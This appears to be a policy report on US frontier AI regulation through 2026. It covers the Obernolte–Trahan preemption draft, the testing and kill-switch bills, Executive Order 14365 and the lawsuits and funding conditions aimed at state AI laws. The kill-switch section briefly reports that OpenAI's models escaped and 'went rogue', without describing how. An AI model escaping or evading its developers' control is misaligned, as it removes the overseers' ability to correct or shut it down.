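The draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. The word "federalizing" may have been chosen to reassure Democrats, but it does describe a real feature of the proposal, which would let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. California's attorney general could no longer sue under SB 53, but could still sue a developer that broke the federal rule replacing it.

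Americans for Responsible Innovation started an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, days before the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the bill would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling and prevent states from responding to new harms.

For frontier developers, that ceiling would be higher than existing state law in at least two respects, penalties and the frequency of audits. It would also apply in every state, not only the three with frontier laws. The main drawback would be losing the laws that states could otherwise pass over the next three years. That loss could be large, since California went from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53 in under 20 months. If an incident exposed a gap in the federal rules, as the Hugging Face hack did in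 SB 53, only Congress could close it by legislation.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but also opposed preemption. He said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Most laws of that kind concern deployment, and the draft would leave deployment laws in place. But some critics thought the preemption clause would reach further in practice. If a state barred companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm, for example, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue in court that the rule regulates development.

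The preemption would expire after three years, and states could then regulate development again unless Congress passed an extension, which would have to get through every veto point in Congress. Under a permanent clause, the states would be the ones needing a new federal law. The three-year limit favors the states in this respect, and it gives companies planning for the long term much less certainty than a permanent clause would.

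Opposition to the draft extended beyond safety groups. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it. A bill that combines restraint with deregulation can attract supporters from both sides or give both a reason to refuse it, and in the summer of 2026 the second effect seems to have been stronger. Trahan's call in November for floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive, moved toward the safety groups but offered less to companies that wanted a single rule.

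### Testing and kill switches

Other members proposed restraints on AI in bills that didn't focus on preemption. These bills were based on two different views, that the federal government lacks information about dangerous models and that it lacks the power to stop them.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to run a program that tests advanced AI and evaluates the risk of incidents such as a loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it" so Congress would know it was happening. A test program could provide some of the evidence that Newsom had found missing in 2024, but a bad test result doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing a model.

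Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, in response to the escape of OpenAI's models and the hack of Hugging Face. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). It would require developers of powerful frontier models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

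Giving a department the power to order shutdowns goes further than SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability but left shutdown orders to courts. The main argument for this is speed, because a model that is breaking into other computers could do a lot of damage before a judge hears the case. But an administration could misuse the power against a company it dislikes, or shut down a model that hospitals and other businesses depend on. A shutdown also wouldn't stop copies of the model that someone has already stolen or downloaded.

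John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a milder bill that would also require a kill switch but let companies control it. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on September 16, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). This procedure avoids committee, debate and the 60-vote threshold, but a single senator can block it by objecting. Kennedy said he did not know whether anyone would. His bill had not become law by the end of November.

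The fourth effort had more powerful sponsors but no public text. Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working with Cruz on a bill that built on one Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. The talks gained urgency when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a report that his resignation largely motivated the senators. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said this was the only viable bill before 2027.

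| Sponsors | Main proposal | Who would act | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Published frameworks, audits and a three-year preemption | Commerce Department; state attorneys general enforce | Restraint and deregulation |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Tests of advanced AI | Energy Department | Restraint |
| Lieu and Moran | Kill switch and shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security | Restraint |
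| Kennedy | Kill switch | The companies | Restraint |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | No text by mid-September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The three bills that name a federal department each name a different one. Trahan defended choosing the Commerce Department by saying it would keep safety work in public view, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Disagreement over which department to name can slow a bill even among people who want one, because different departments usually come under different congressional committees.

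### Why no bill had enough support in September 2026

First, the bills lacked support from the majority party's leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, thought the companies' warnings about human extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. His objection to a moratorium doesn't apply to the bipartisan bills described above, because none of them would impose a general one.

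Under self-regulation, a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each may keep going even if all would prefer a slower pace. Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican, took a position between Johnson's and the Democrats'. He rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a "hoax" and wanted companies to design their own rules first. Congress could then write some of those rules into law, with consequences for companies that broke them.

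Trump opposed new restrictions. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Ten months earlier he had asked Congress for a single federal standard. The two positions are compatible if the standard mainly removes state duties and adds few federal ones, but Democrats had already refused that version. His opposition also gave Republican leaders less reason to spend floor time on a safety bill, since he could veto it.

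In the Senate, Cruz said the Commerce Committee was "working hard" toward a possible markup on AI and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had given feedback in the past but was not in the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach and wanted strong federal standards with independent testing. She also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Her position left room for a trade, but Cruz would have had to accept much more regulation than he had supported in 2025.

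Democrats were divided too. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, but some other Democrats disliked her bill's preemption clause.

None of the bills failed a cloture vote, because their sponsors couldn't get them that far. But the 60-vote rule still affected the talks. It meant Thune and Cruz needed Democratic votes, which is one reason they were negotiating with Klobuchar.

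Congress also had little time. Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Bills that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

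### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the change in control won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The biggest immediate change is that Democrats will set the agenda, since they will choose the speaker, the Senate majority leader and the committee chairs. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is next in line for it. A bill that only preempts state laws will have trouble getting a committee hearing, let alone a vote. Democratic chairs can also summon company executives and demand documents without 60 votes or the president's agreement.

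Passing a law will still require Republicans, as the numbers show. The table assumes that every seat is filled and every member votes.

| Stage | Votes needed | Votes that can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House passage | 218 of 435 | 218 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 41 |
| House override of a veto | 290 of 435 | 146 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 of 100 | 34 |

Suppose Democrats had 53 senators, the number Republicans had in 2025, and 235 House members. They would need seven Republican senators to end debate on a safety bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need 14 Republican senators and 55 House Republicans. Even with 57 Democratic senators, an override would require ten Republicans in the Senate.

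The Senate's 60-vote rule protected state laws from federal preemption in 2025. From January, 41 Republicans voting together will be able to use the rule to block bills that impose new federal duties on developers. Democrats could change the rule by majority vote if they were united, but Trump could still veto such a bill.

A stand-alone law is therefore most likely to come from a bargain that Trump would sign, which would probably have to include some preemption. Both sides have reasons to bargain, since developers will face more state laws if Congress does nothing, and Democrats can't impose federal duties over Trump's objection without many Republican votes. Trahan's floor preemption may be too little for Republicans, and Cantwell would not accept a full ceiling with weak duties. A possible compromise is a ceiling that covers only a few subjects, expires after a fixed period and comes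 with federal audits. The June draft was close to that, and it satisfied neither the industry nor the safety groups.

Democrats could instead attach safety duties to the defence bill for fiscal 2028, the first that their own committee chairs will write. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to block the duties. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to add a repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Most Republicans who voted in the Senate supported the override, but that bill contained no disputed technology measure. Safety duties for AI developers would be disputed, and Republican negotiators could call them a poison pill, as Schatz did with preemption in 2025.

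## Executive orders, lawsuits and funding conditions aimed at state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after Republican leaders had failed to get preemption into the budget bill and then the defence bill. The order needed no vote in Congress, but it could only tell federal officials how to use powers they already had, so it faced other veto points in agencies and courts. By the following autumn, the Justice Department had joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and backed another, though neither concerned a frontier AI law. Most of the order's other projects were late or unfinished.

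### What the order told agencies to do

In the official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump makes three complaints about state AI laws. Fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. And some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's own borders. Trump wanted Congress to replace these laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and told his administration to act against the most onerous ones in the meantime:

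- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws. The list had to cover laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- Commerce also had 90 days to declare states on the list ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
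- Every agency had to consider attaching a similar condition to its other discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while the grant ran.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when federal law preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
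- Two White House advisers had to draft a legislative proposal, which the White House sent to Congress in March 2026.

The order's legislative proposal exempts state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure, and on the state's own purchase and use of AI, but the exemptions don't apply to the rest of the order. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) points out that nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Some commentators expected officials to leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock doubted that a blanket policy of doing so would work, because states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety laws.

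The executive order does not exempt frontier AI laws. A draft leaked in November criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, but the final order names only a Colorado law on discrimination. Bullock thought this change lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

The table shows what each part of the order rests on and how far it is known to have got by early December 2026.

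| Instrument | Legal power | Deadline | Result | Where it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuits against states | The attorney general's existing power to litigate | January 10, 2026, for the task force | Task force created on January 9; department active in two cases | Federal courts |
| List of onerous laws | Commerce's advisory role on communications policy | March 11, 2026 | No list known | Commerce's own review |
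| Condition on broadband money | The broadband program's statute | March 11, 2026 | Partial guidance on the money; no known rule on AI laws | Courts; Congress |
| Conditions on other grants | The statute behind each grant | None | No condition known | Courts; Congress |
| FCC disclosure standard | The Communications Act, if it covers AI | 90 days after the list | No proceeding under the order known | FCC procedure; courts |
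| FTC policy statement | The federal ban on deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposal on July 1; no final version known | A vote of the commission; courts |

The order counts as deregulation, and so far the result is mostly delay.

### The missing list

The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo dated January 9, a day before its deadline (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). In November 2026, the department announced a second task force with a different job, which is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

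The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for publishing its evaluation of state AI laws. Six weeks later, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) raised the question of whether the evaluation had played any part in the Colorado case. The evaluation was still unpublished in May, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

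Commerce's delay in publishing the list held up much of the order. A state loses broadband money only if its law is on the list, and the FCC's 90-day period starts only when the list is published. The task force can act without the list, because the order lets it challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the administration's policy.

Any explanation of Commerce's motives is a guess. The department may have found the work difficult, but it also had reasons to wait. A list would give states a concrete decision to challenge in court. If it applied one standard to every state, it might also have embarrassed the president's allies, because Republican-controlled Utah and Texas have passed prominent AI laws too. And while the list is unpublished, legislatures can't be sure which laws it will include.

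### Broadband money as leverage

The threat to withhold funding involves far more money than the optional payment in the Senate's 2025 moratorium. In June 2025, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the $42.45 billion BEAD program, made states bid out their broadband projects again and favor the cheapest. States now plan to spend $18.2 billion on building networks, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026), which leaves an estimated $22.5 billion for other uses. The order's condition applies to this leftover money, which would come to about $400 million each if divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program.

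Bullock considered the funding threat the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. He cited an argument by Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that small conservative states with many rural residents need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to give it up. If so, the condition put the least pressure on the two states whose frontier AI laws the administration had most reason to target.

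The Constitution limits the conditions that the federal government can attach to grants. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age under 21. Congress had set that condition, and it had an obvious connection to road safety. The AI condition has no obvious connection to broadband, and Congress did not set it. Congress wrote a formula for dividing BEAD money among the states and never told NTIA to judge their AI laws. The Senate had also removed a moratorium on state AI laws that was tied to the same program.

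The administration responds that a patchwork of AI laws threatens the broadband program, along with AI applications that need fast networks. Bullock found this "a hard argument to take seriously", and it is difficult to see how requiring an AI developer to publish a safety plan would prevent broadband construction.

States can also point to a recent case. The Department of Transportation had tried to make grant recipients help enforce immigration law, and a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against it in November 2025. The judge gave three reasons:

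- The department had exceeded the powers that Congress gave it.
- Its decision was arbitrary, which violates the statute on agency procedure.
- The conditions violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

A challenge over BEAD would be harder to win. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions on the program from the agency procedure statute, which rules out the second argument. It also told courts hearing cases under the BEAD statute to overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could reply that this restriction doesn't cover claims that NTIA exceeded its powers, but courts accept such arguments only in narrow circumstances. Bullock concluded that "no one knows for sure" who would win.

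NTIA has not enforced the funding condition. Its administrator, Arielle Roth, said on December 2, 2025, that the agency was assuming states could use their savings, though "nothing has been finalized", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Luján (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in February that states would keep the money. On March 6, NTIA postponed its guidance on permitted uses and on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

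On September 3, the agency assigned some of the money to a new round of bidding and left other uses for a later update (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). By the end of the month, senators of both parties, including Republicans Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Susan Collins of Maine, were pressing the administration for answers about the funds; Commerce had repeatedly missed its own deadlines (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*).

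The delay has kept leftover money from states with and without disputed AI laws. That makes it a poor way to punish particular states, and it has turned some members of the president's party against the delay. But Bullock warned that even the prospect of losing the money for a few years might deter some states from legislating.

### Whether an agency can preempt state law on its own

Federal regulations can preempt state laws, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the FCC in Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986), when the agency tried to override state accounting rules for local telephone rates. The Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power.

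The FCC had begun looking for authority to preempt state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In September 2025 it asked whether such laws might effectively prohibit telecommunications services, given that phone companies increasingly use AI. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state rules that have this effect. One of the agency's notices invited commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority, according to Regulatory Oversight, so it apparently did not consider the matter settled. The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would start the proceeding on a disclosure standard, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025).

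State attorneys general replied to the FCC's September inquiry on December 18. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* lists the kinds of laws they defended, including rules on consumer scams and on the use of AI to set rents. The attorneys general argued that none of these laws was "remotely related" to keeping telecommunications companies out of a market. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reports their argument that if the FCC could regulate state oversight of every decision made by software, its authority would extend to "the entire economy", including self-driving cars and legal practice.

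The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made the same basic objection. With two other groups, EPIC (2026) told the FCC that Congress had given the agency no jurisdiction to preempt state AI regulation. They also called preemption unpopular, citing the states' activity on AI policy and persistent opposition to preemption attempts in Congress.

Some supporters of preemption also doubt that the FCC has the legal authority to do it. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who wants Congress to preempt state AI laws but called an attempt by the FCC "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FCC's theory might work against a state law that stopped a phone company from using AI to run its network, but it does not fit SB 53, which regulates companies that train AI models. The FCC's authority matters because a federal disclosure standard is the part of the order that most resembles SB 53 and the RAISE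 Act, so it could replace most of what they require.

The FTC at least has a statute that applies to AI companies, since the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in most of the economy. The commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement, and the FTC (2026) set July 31 as the closing date. Its argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies present their systems as accurate and useful, so consumers expect objective answers.
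2. A company that secretly steers a model toward an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving its customers.
3. Colorado's law appears to push companies into altering their models' answers for the state's ideological ends.
4. A state law that conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme is "impliedly preempted".

This is conflict preemption, and it applies only if the third step is true. Bullock, writing about Colorado's original law before the FTC published its proposal, argued that no part of the law required an untruthful answer. The law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and a company could avoid deceiving anyone by explaining how its system worked. He also found no case in which the FTC had used its power over deception to preempt a state's civil rights or consumer protection law.

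Critics of the proposal attacked the other steps. In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complained that the commission had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that the statement exceeded the commission's authority and could not preempt laws that Congress had left in place.

A policy statement doesn't bind courts or cancel a state law. It would become useful if a company or the Justice Department cited it in a lawsuit. Even if a judge accepted the statement's whole theory, it would do little against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws require developers to disclose their safety practices and don't dictate what their models should answer.

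### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, suits the administration because the Justice Department can use it without any new statute or regulation.

The leading recent case is National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens, or from their offspring, and nearly all the affected farms are in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge because California did not favor its own farmers. It also refused to invalidate a law merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. The ruling greatly weakens Trump's complaint about states regulating beyond their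 borders, since a state can usually set conditions for products sold on its own territory.

Opponents of state AI laws prefer the older test from Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), a case about Arizona's requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. The Court held that even a law that treats everyone alike fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that bills such as the RAISE Act would fail this test because they were unlikely to make anyone much safer.

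Bullock replies that this is a disagreement about policy, and the Court in Ross left such judgments mostly to voters and legislators. In Pike, the Court also distinguished Arizona's rule from safety laws, where it has long accepted local regulation. The argument looks particularly weak against SB 53, because several of the largest developers the law covers are headquartered in California. New York's duties fall mostly on companies from other states, but they would apply equally to a developer based in New York.

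A state could still lose such a case. A court would probably strike down a law that exempted the state's own AI companies from duties it placed on out-of-state companies. The Pike test weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, so a judge who doubted that audits or safety plans prevented catastrophes would have some room to rule for the companies. Bullock thought the task force might well defeat one or more state AI laws on this ground, but that the best-known frontier safety laws would likely survive.

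### The First Amendment

First Amendment challenges are probably a more serious threat to frontier AI laws, because most of the laws' remaining duties are to publish or report something. The order directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

One precedent is X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), in which a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court reasoned that the requirements made companies state their views on controversial subjects.

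A developer could argue that a safety framework is also a forced statement of opinion, on how likely a catastrophe is and what risk is acceptable. California could answer that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about their products and procedures, such as how they test models and protect them from theft. Courts generally allow states to require factual information about products. The outcome might differ by provision, since a duty to report the theft of a model looks much more likely to survive a challenge than a duty to justify a risk assessment in public.

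The First Amendment also limits the federal government. Fentonmiller cited Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection. On this view, a company makes editorial choices when it decides how its model responds, and the FTC should not police those choices for accuracy. EFF similarly objected that the FTC would become an "arbiter" of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

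If choices about a model's answers are protected speech, Colorado can't dictate them, but the FTC will also have trouble punishing a company for making the wrong ones. The administration could try to avoid this contradiction by limiting the FTC's theory to companies that mislead customers about what they are buying, since the Constitution does not protect false advertising.

### The fight over Colorado's AI law

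Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The law, which did not address catastrophic risks from frontier AI, required developers of certain AI systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care against such discrimination and to keep extensive records.

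The law faced opposition and delay before any federal official went to court. Polis had criticized it from the start and, according to Bullock, even supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 30, 2026, and attempts to amend it continued in spring 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026, in the federal district court in Colorado. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would suspend the law while the case went on. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) took the lawsuit as a sign of growing doubt that the legislature would change the law in time. xAI relied on the First and Fourteenth Amendments, Fox News reported.

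The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, filing its own complaint against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, and asking the court to declare the law invalid and block it, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department did not tell Axios whether the new task force had prepared the filing. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, called the filing the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case.

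The Justice Department's public case centered on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which bars states from discriminating by race or sex. It did not center on interstate commerce or preemption by federal regulations, the two grounds the order mentions first. The department argued that the law made companies prevent disparate impact, meaning unintended unequal results, and that this would push them to treat people differently by race or sex. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado could reply that its law covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, but this doesn't answer the objection to the diversity exemption.

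A victory on these grounds would not have helped the department against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because neither law contains duties based on race or sex.

Jenner & Block reported that xAI agreed to hold back its motion for an injunction until Weiser had finished writing rules under the law, and that the state would not enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided the motion. This temporarily protected xAI without a ruling on whether the law was constitutional. Other companies still had to prepare for June 30.

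In May, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado's legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, a lighter law that concentrates on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The change removed most of what the parties were disputing. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a law once the state has repealed it, and there is no known ruling on whether the original act was constitutional.

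The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the governor's dislike of the law, the earlier postponement and the approaching start date would explain the repeal without it. The repeal was deregulation by a state legislature, and no court blocked the original law.

The federal campaign continued after the repeal. On July 1 the FTC published its proposed statement, which PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) interprets as also aimed at the revised law. The FTC's theory of forced deception is harder to apply to the new text, because requiring a company to explain its system gives customers more information.

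### Courts as veto points

Unlike the other veto points, a court acts only after a bill has become law, and only if somebody with a stake in the law sues. But a preliminary injunction can have much the same effect as a veto. Before any trial, one judge can suspend a law that both houses and the governor approved if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. The state can appeal, but it can't override the judge by passing the same law again.

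Minnesota faced this risk in the summer of 2026, over a law that isn't a frontier AI law either. *Musk's xAI sues Minn.* (ABC News, 2026) reported that xAI had sued over the state's ban on "nudification" technology on websites and apps, the first such law in the country. By August 20, the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI, and a federal judge was considering an injunction, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

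As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company is known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and neither law is on any known federal list. Many people expected otherwise when Trump signed the order. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the state the order would hit hardest, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

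One likely reason is the lack of a willing plaintiff. Bullock observed that a company with a good case against a costly state law would not need to wait for the Justice Department. But SB 53 costs the largest developers little, OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed similar laws, and a developer that sued to avoid publishing its safety plan would attract bad publicity. The department could sue by itself, but it would need a stronger argument than those it has used so far. New York's amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later, so new challenges may follow once companies have to comply.

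Courts can also stop the administration. If Commerce withholds broadband money or the FCC adopts a disclosure standard, states can sue, and they would have the better case on the FCC's powers. So far the agencies have done little that states can challenge. A threat is hard to challenge in court if the agency never carries it out, even if it influences legislators.

### Whether the threat changed state bills

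There is some evidence that the order discouraged states from passing AI laws, chiefly the drop that Babwah Brennen found in the number of states enacting them by July 2026. But federal pressure had not dramatically reduced the total number of laws, and part of the drop occurred because four states, including Texas, hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years. The White House's direct pressure on Utah is a clearer case of federal influence, but it was applied through phone calls and a memo to state leaders and did not depend on the order.

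*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press story by Levy (2026), reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Levy found that lawmakers had dropped some broad proposals, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, and returned with narrower bills. But he attributed the retreat mainly to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier versions because they thought them too hard on the industry.

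The federal measures have had the least visible effect on frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the executive order. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, while its share of the leftover broadband money was still undecided. Seven weeks later, NTIA approved the state's plan for building broadband networks.

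## Which side the veto points held back

Between 2024 and early December 2026, fifteen notable proposals to restrain frontier AI developers or free them from state rules faced veto points. Among the eight that reached a decision, restraint bills did better, with three of five becoming law compared with none of the three deregulation proposals. But two of those laws passed only after losing their strictest duties, and six more restraint proposals were stuck.

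The size column is a rough judgment of how much the strictest version of each proposal would have changed:

- 3: bans or shuts down dangerous models, or suspends most state AI laws
- 2: requires outside audits or a shutdown capability, or removes part of the states' powers or of developers' liability
- 1: requires disclosure, incident reports or government tests

| Attempt | Direction | Size | Veto point | Result | What survived |
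| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | Restraint | 3 | Committees; governor | Diluted, then blocked | No law, but several ideas returned in SB 53 |
| SB 53, California | Restraint | 2 | Governor | Diluted and passed | Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act, New York | Restraint | 3 | Governor | Diluted and passed | Frameworks, incident reports, a new office |
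| HB 286, Utah | Restraint | 1 | House, before a floor vote | Blocked | Nothing |
| SB 315, Illinois | Restraint | 2 | None stopped it | Passed | Frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits |
| HB 4668, Michigan | Restraint | 2 | Legislature | Delayed | Pending in June 2026 |
| S. 2630, Massachusetts | Restraint | 1 | Legislature | Delayed | Pending in June 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Restraint | 1 | Congress, before a floor vote | Delayed | Bill expires in January 2027 |
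| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | Restraint | 3 | Congress, before a floor vote | Delayed | Bill expires in January 2027 |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill | Restraint | 2 | Senate | Delayed | Bill expires in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act and the June draft | Both | 2 each way | House floor | Delayed | Bill expires in January 2027 |
| Moratorium in the budget bill | Deregulation | 3 | Byrd rule; Senate floor | Diluted, then blocked | Nothing |
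| Preemption in the defence bill | Deregulation | 3 | Negotiators; threat of the 60-vote rule | Blocked | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365 | Deregulation | 2 | Agencies; courts | Delayed | A task force and two court cases |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Deregulation | 2 | Senate committee | Blocked | Nothing |

The score for the defence bill is a guess because its sponsors never published a text. HB 286 is listed under the House because PRIA's record shows that it never left that chamber, although the business news site PYMNTS reported that it died in the state Senate. SB 315 represents the whole Illinois effort because it absorbed much of a rival bill. Three other state measures are left out because frontier models were not their main subject. Florida's AI Bill of Rights would add one blocked restraint, or two if its special session attempt is counted separately, since LexBlog reported that the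 Senate passed it again and it died in the House again. Connecticut's whistleblower protection would add a restraint that passed. Colorado's repeal of its discrimination law would add the only deregulatory measure to succeed in a legislature.

The table omits two federal actions because they needed nobody's agreement outside the executive branch. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the order had been the most comprehensive federal action on AI for only fifteen months. According to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026, that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Although the first action removed regulation and the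 second imposed a restriction, both moved much faster than anything in the table.

### Four other ways to count

| Way of counting | Restraint: passed | Restraint: blocked | Restraint: delayed | Deregulation: passed | Deregulation: blocked | Deregulation: delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final result | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Dilution counts as blocking | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
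| Weighted by size | 4 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| FRONTIER Act as restraint only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act as deregulation only | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

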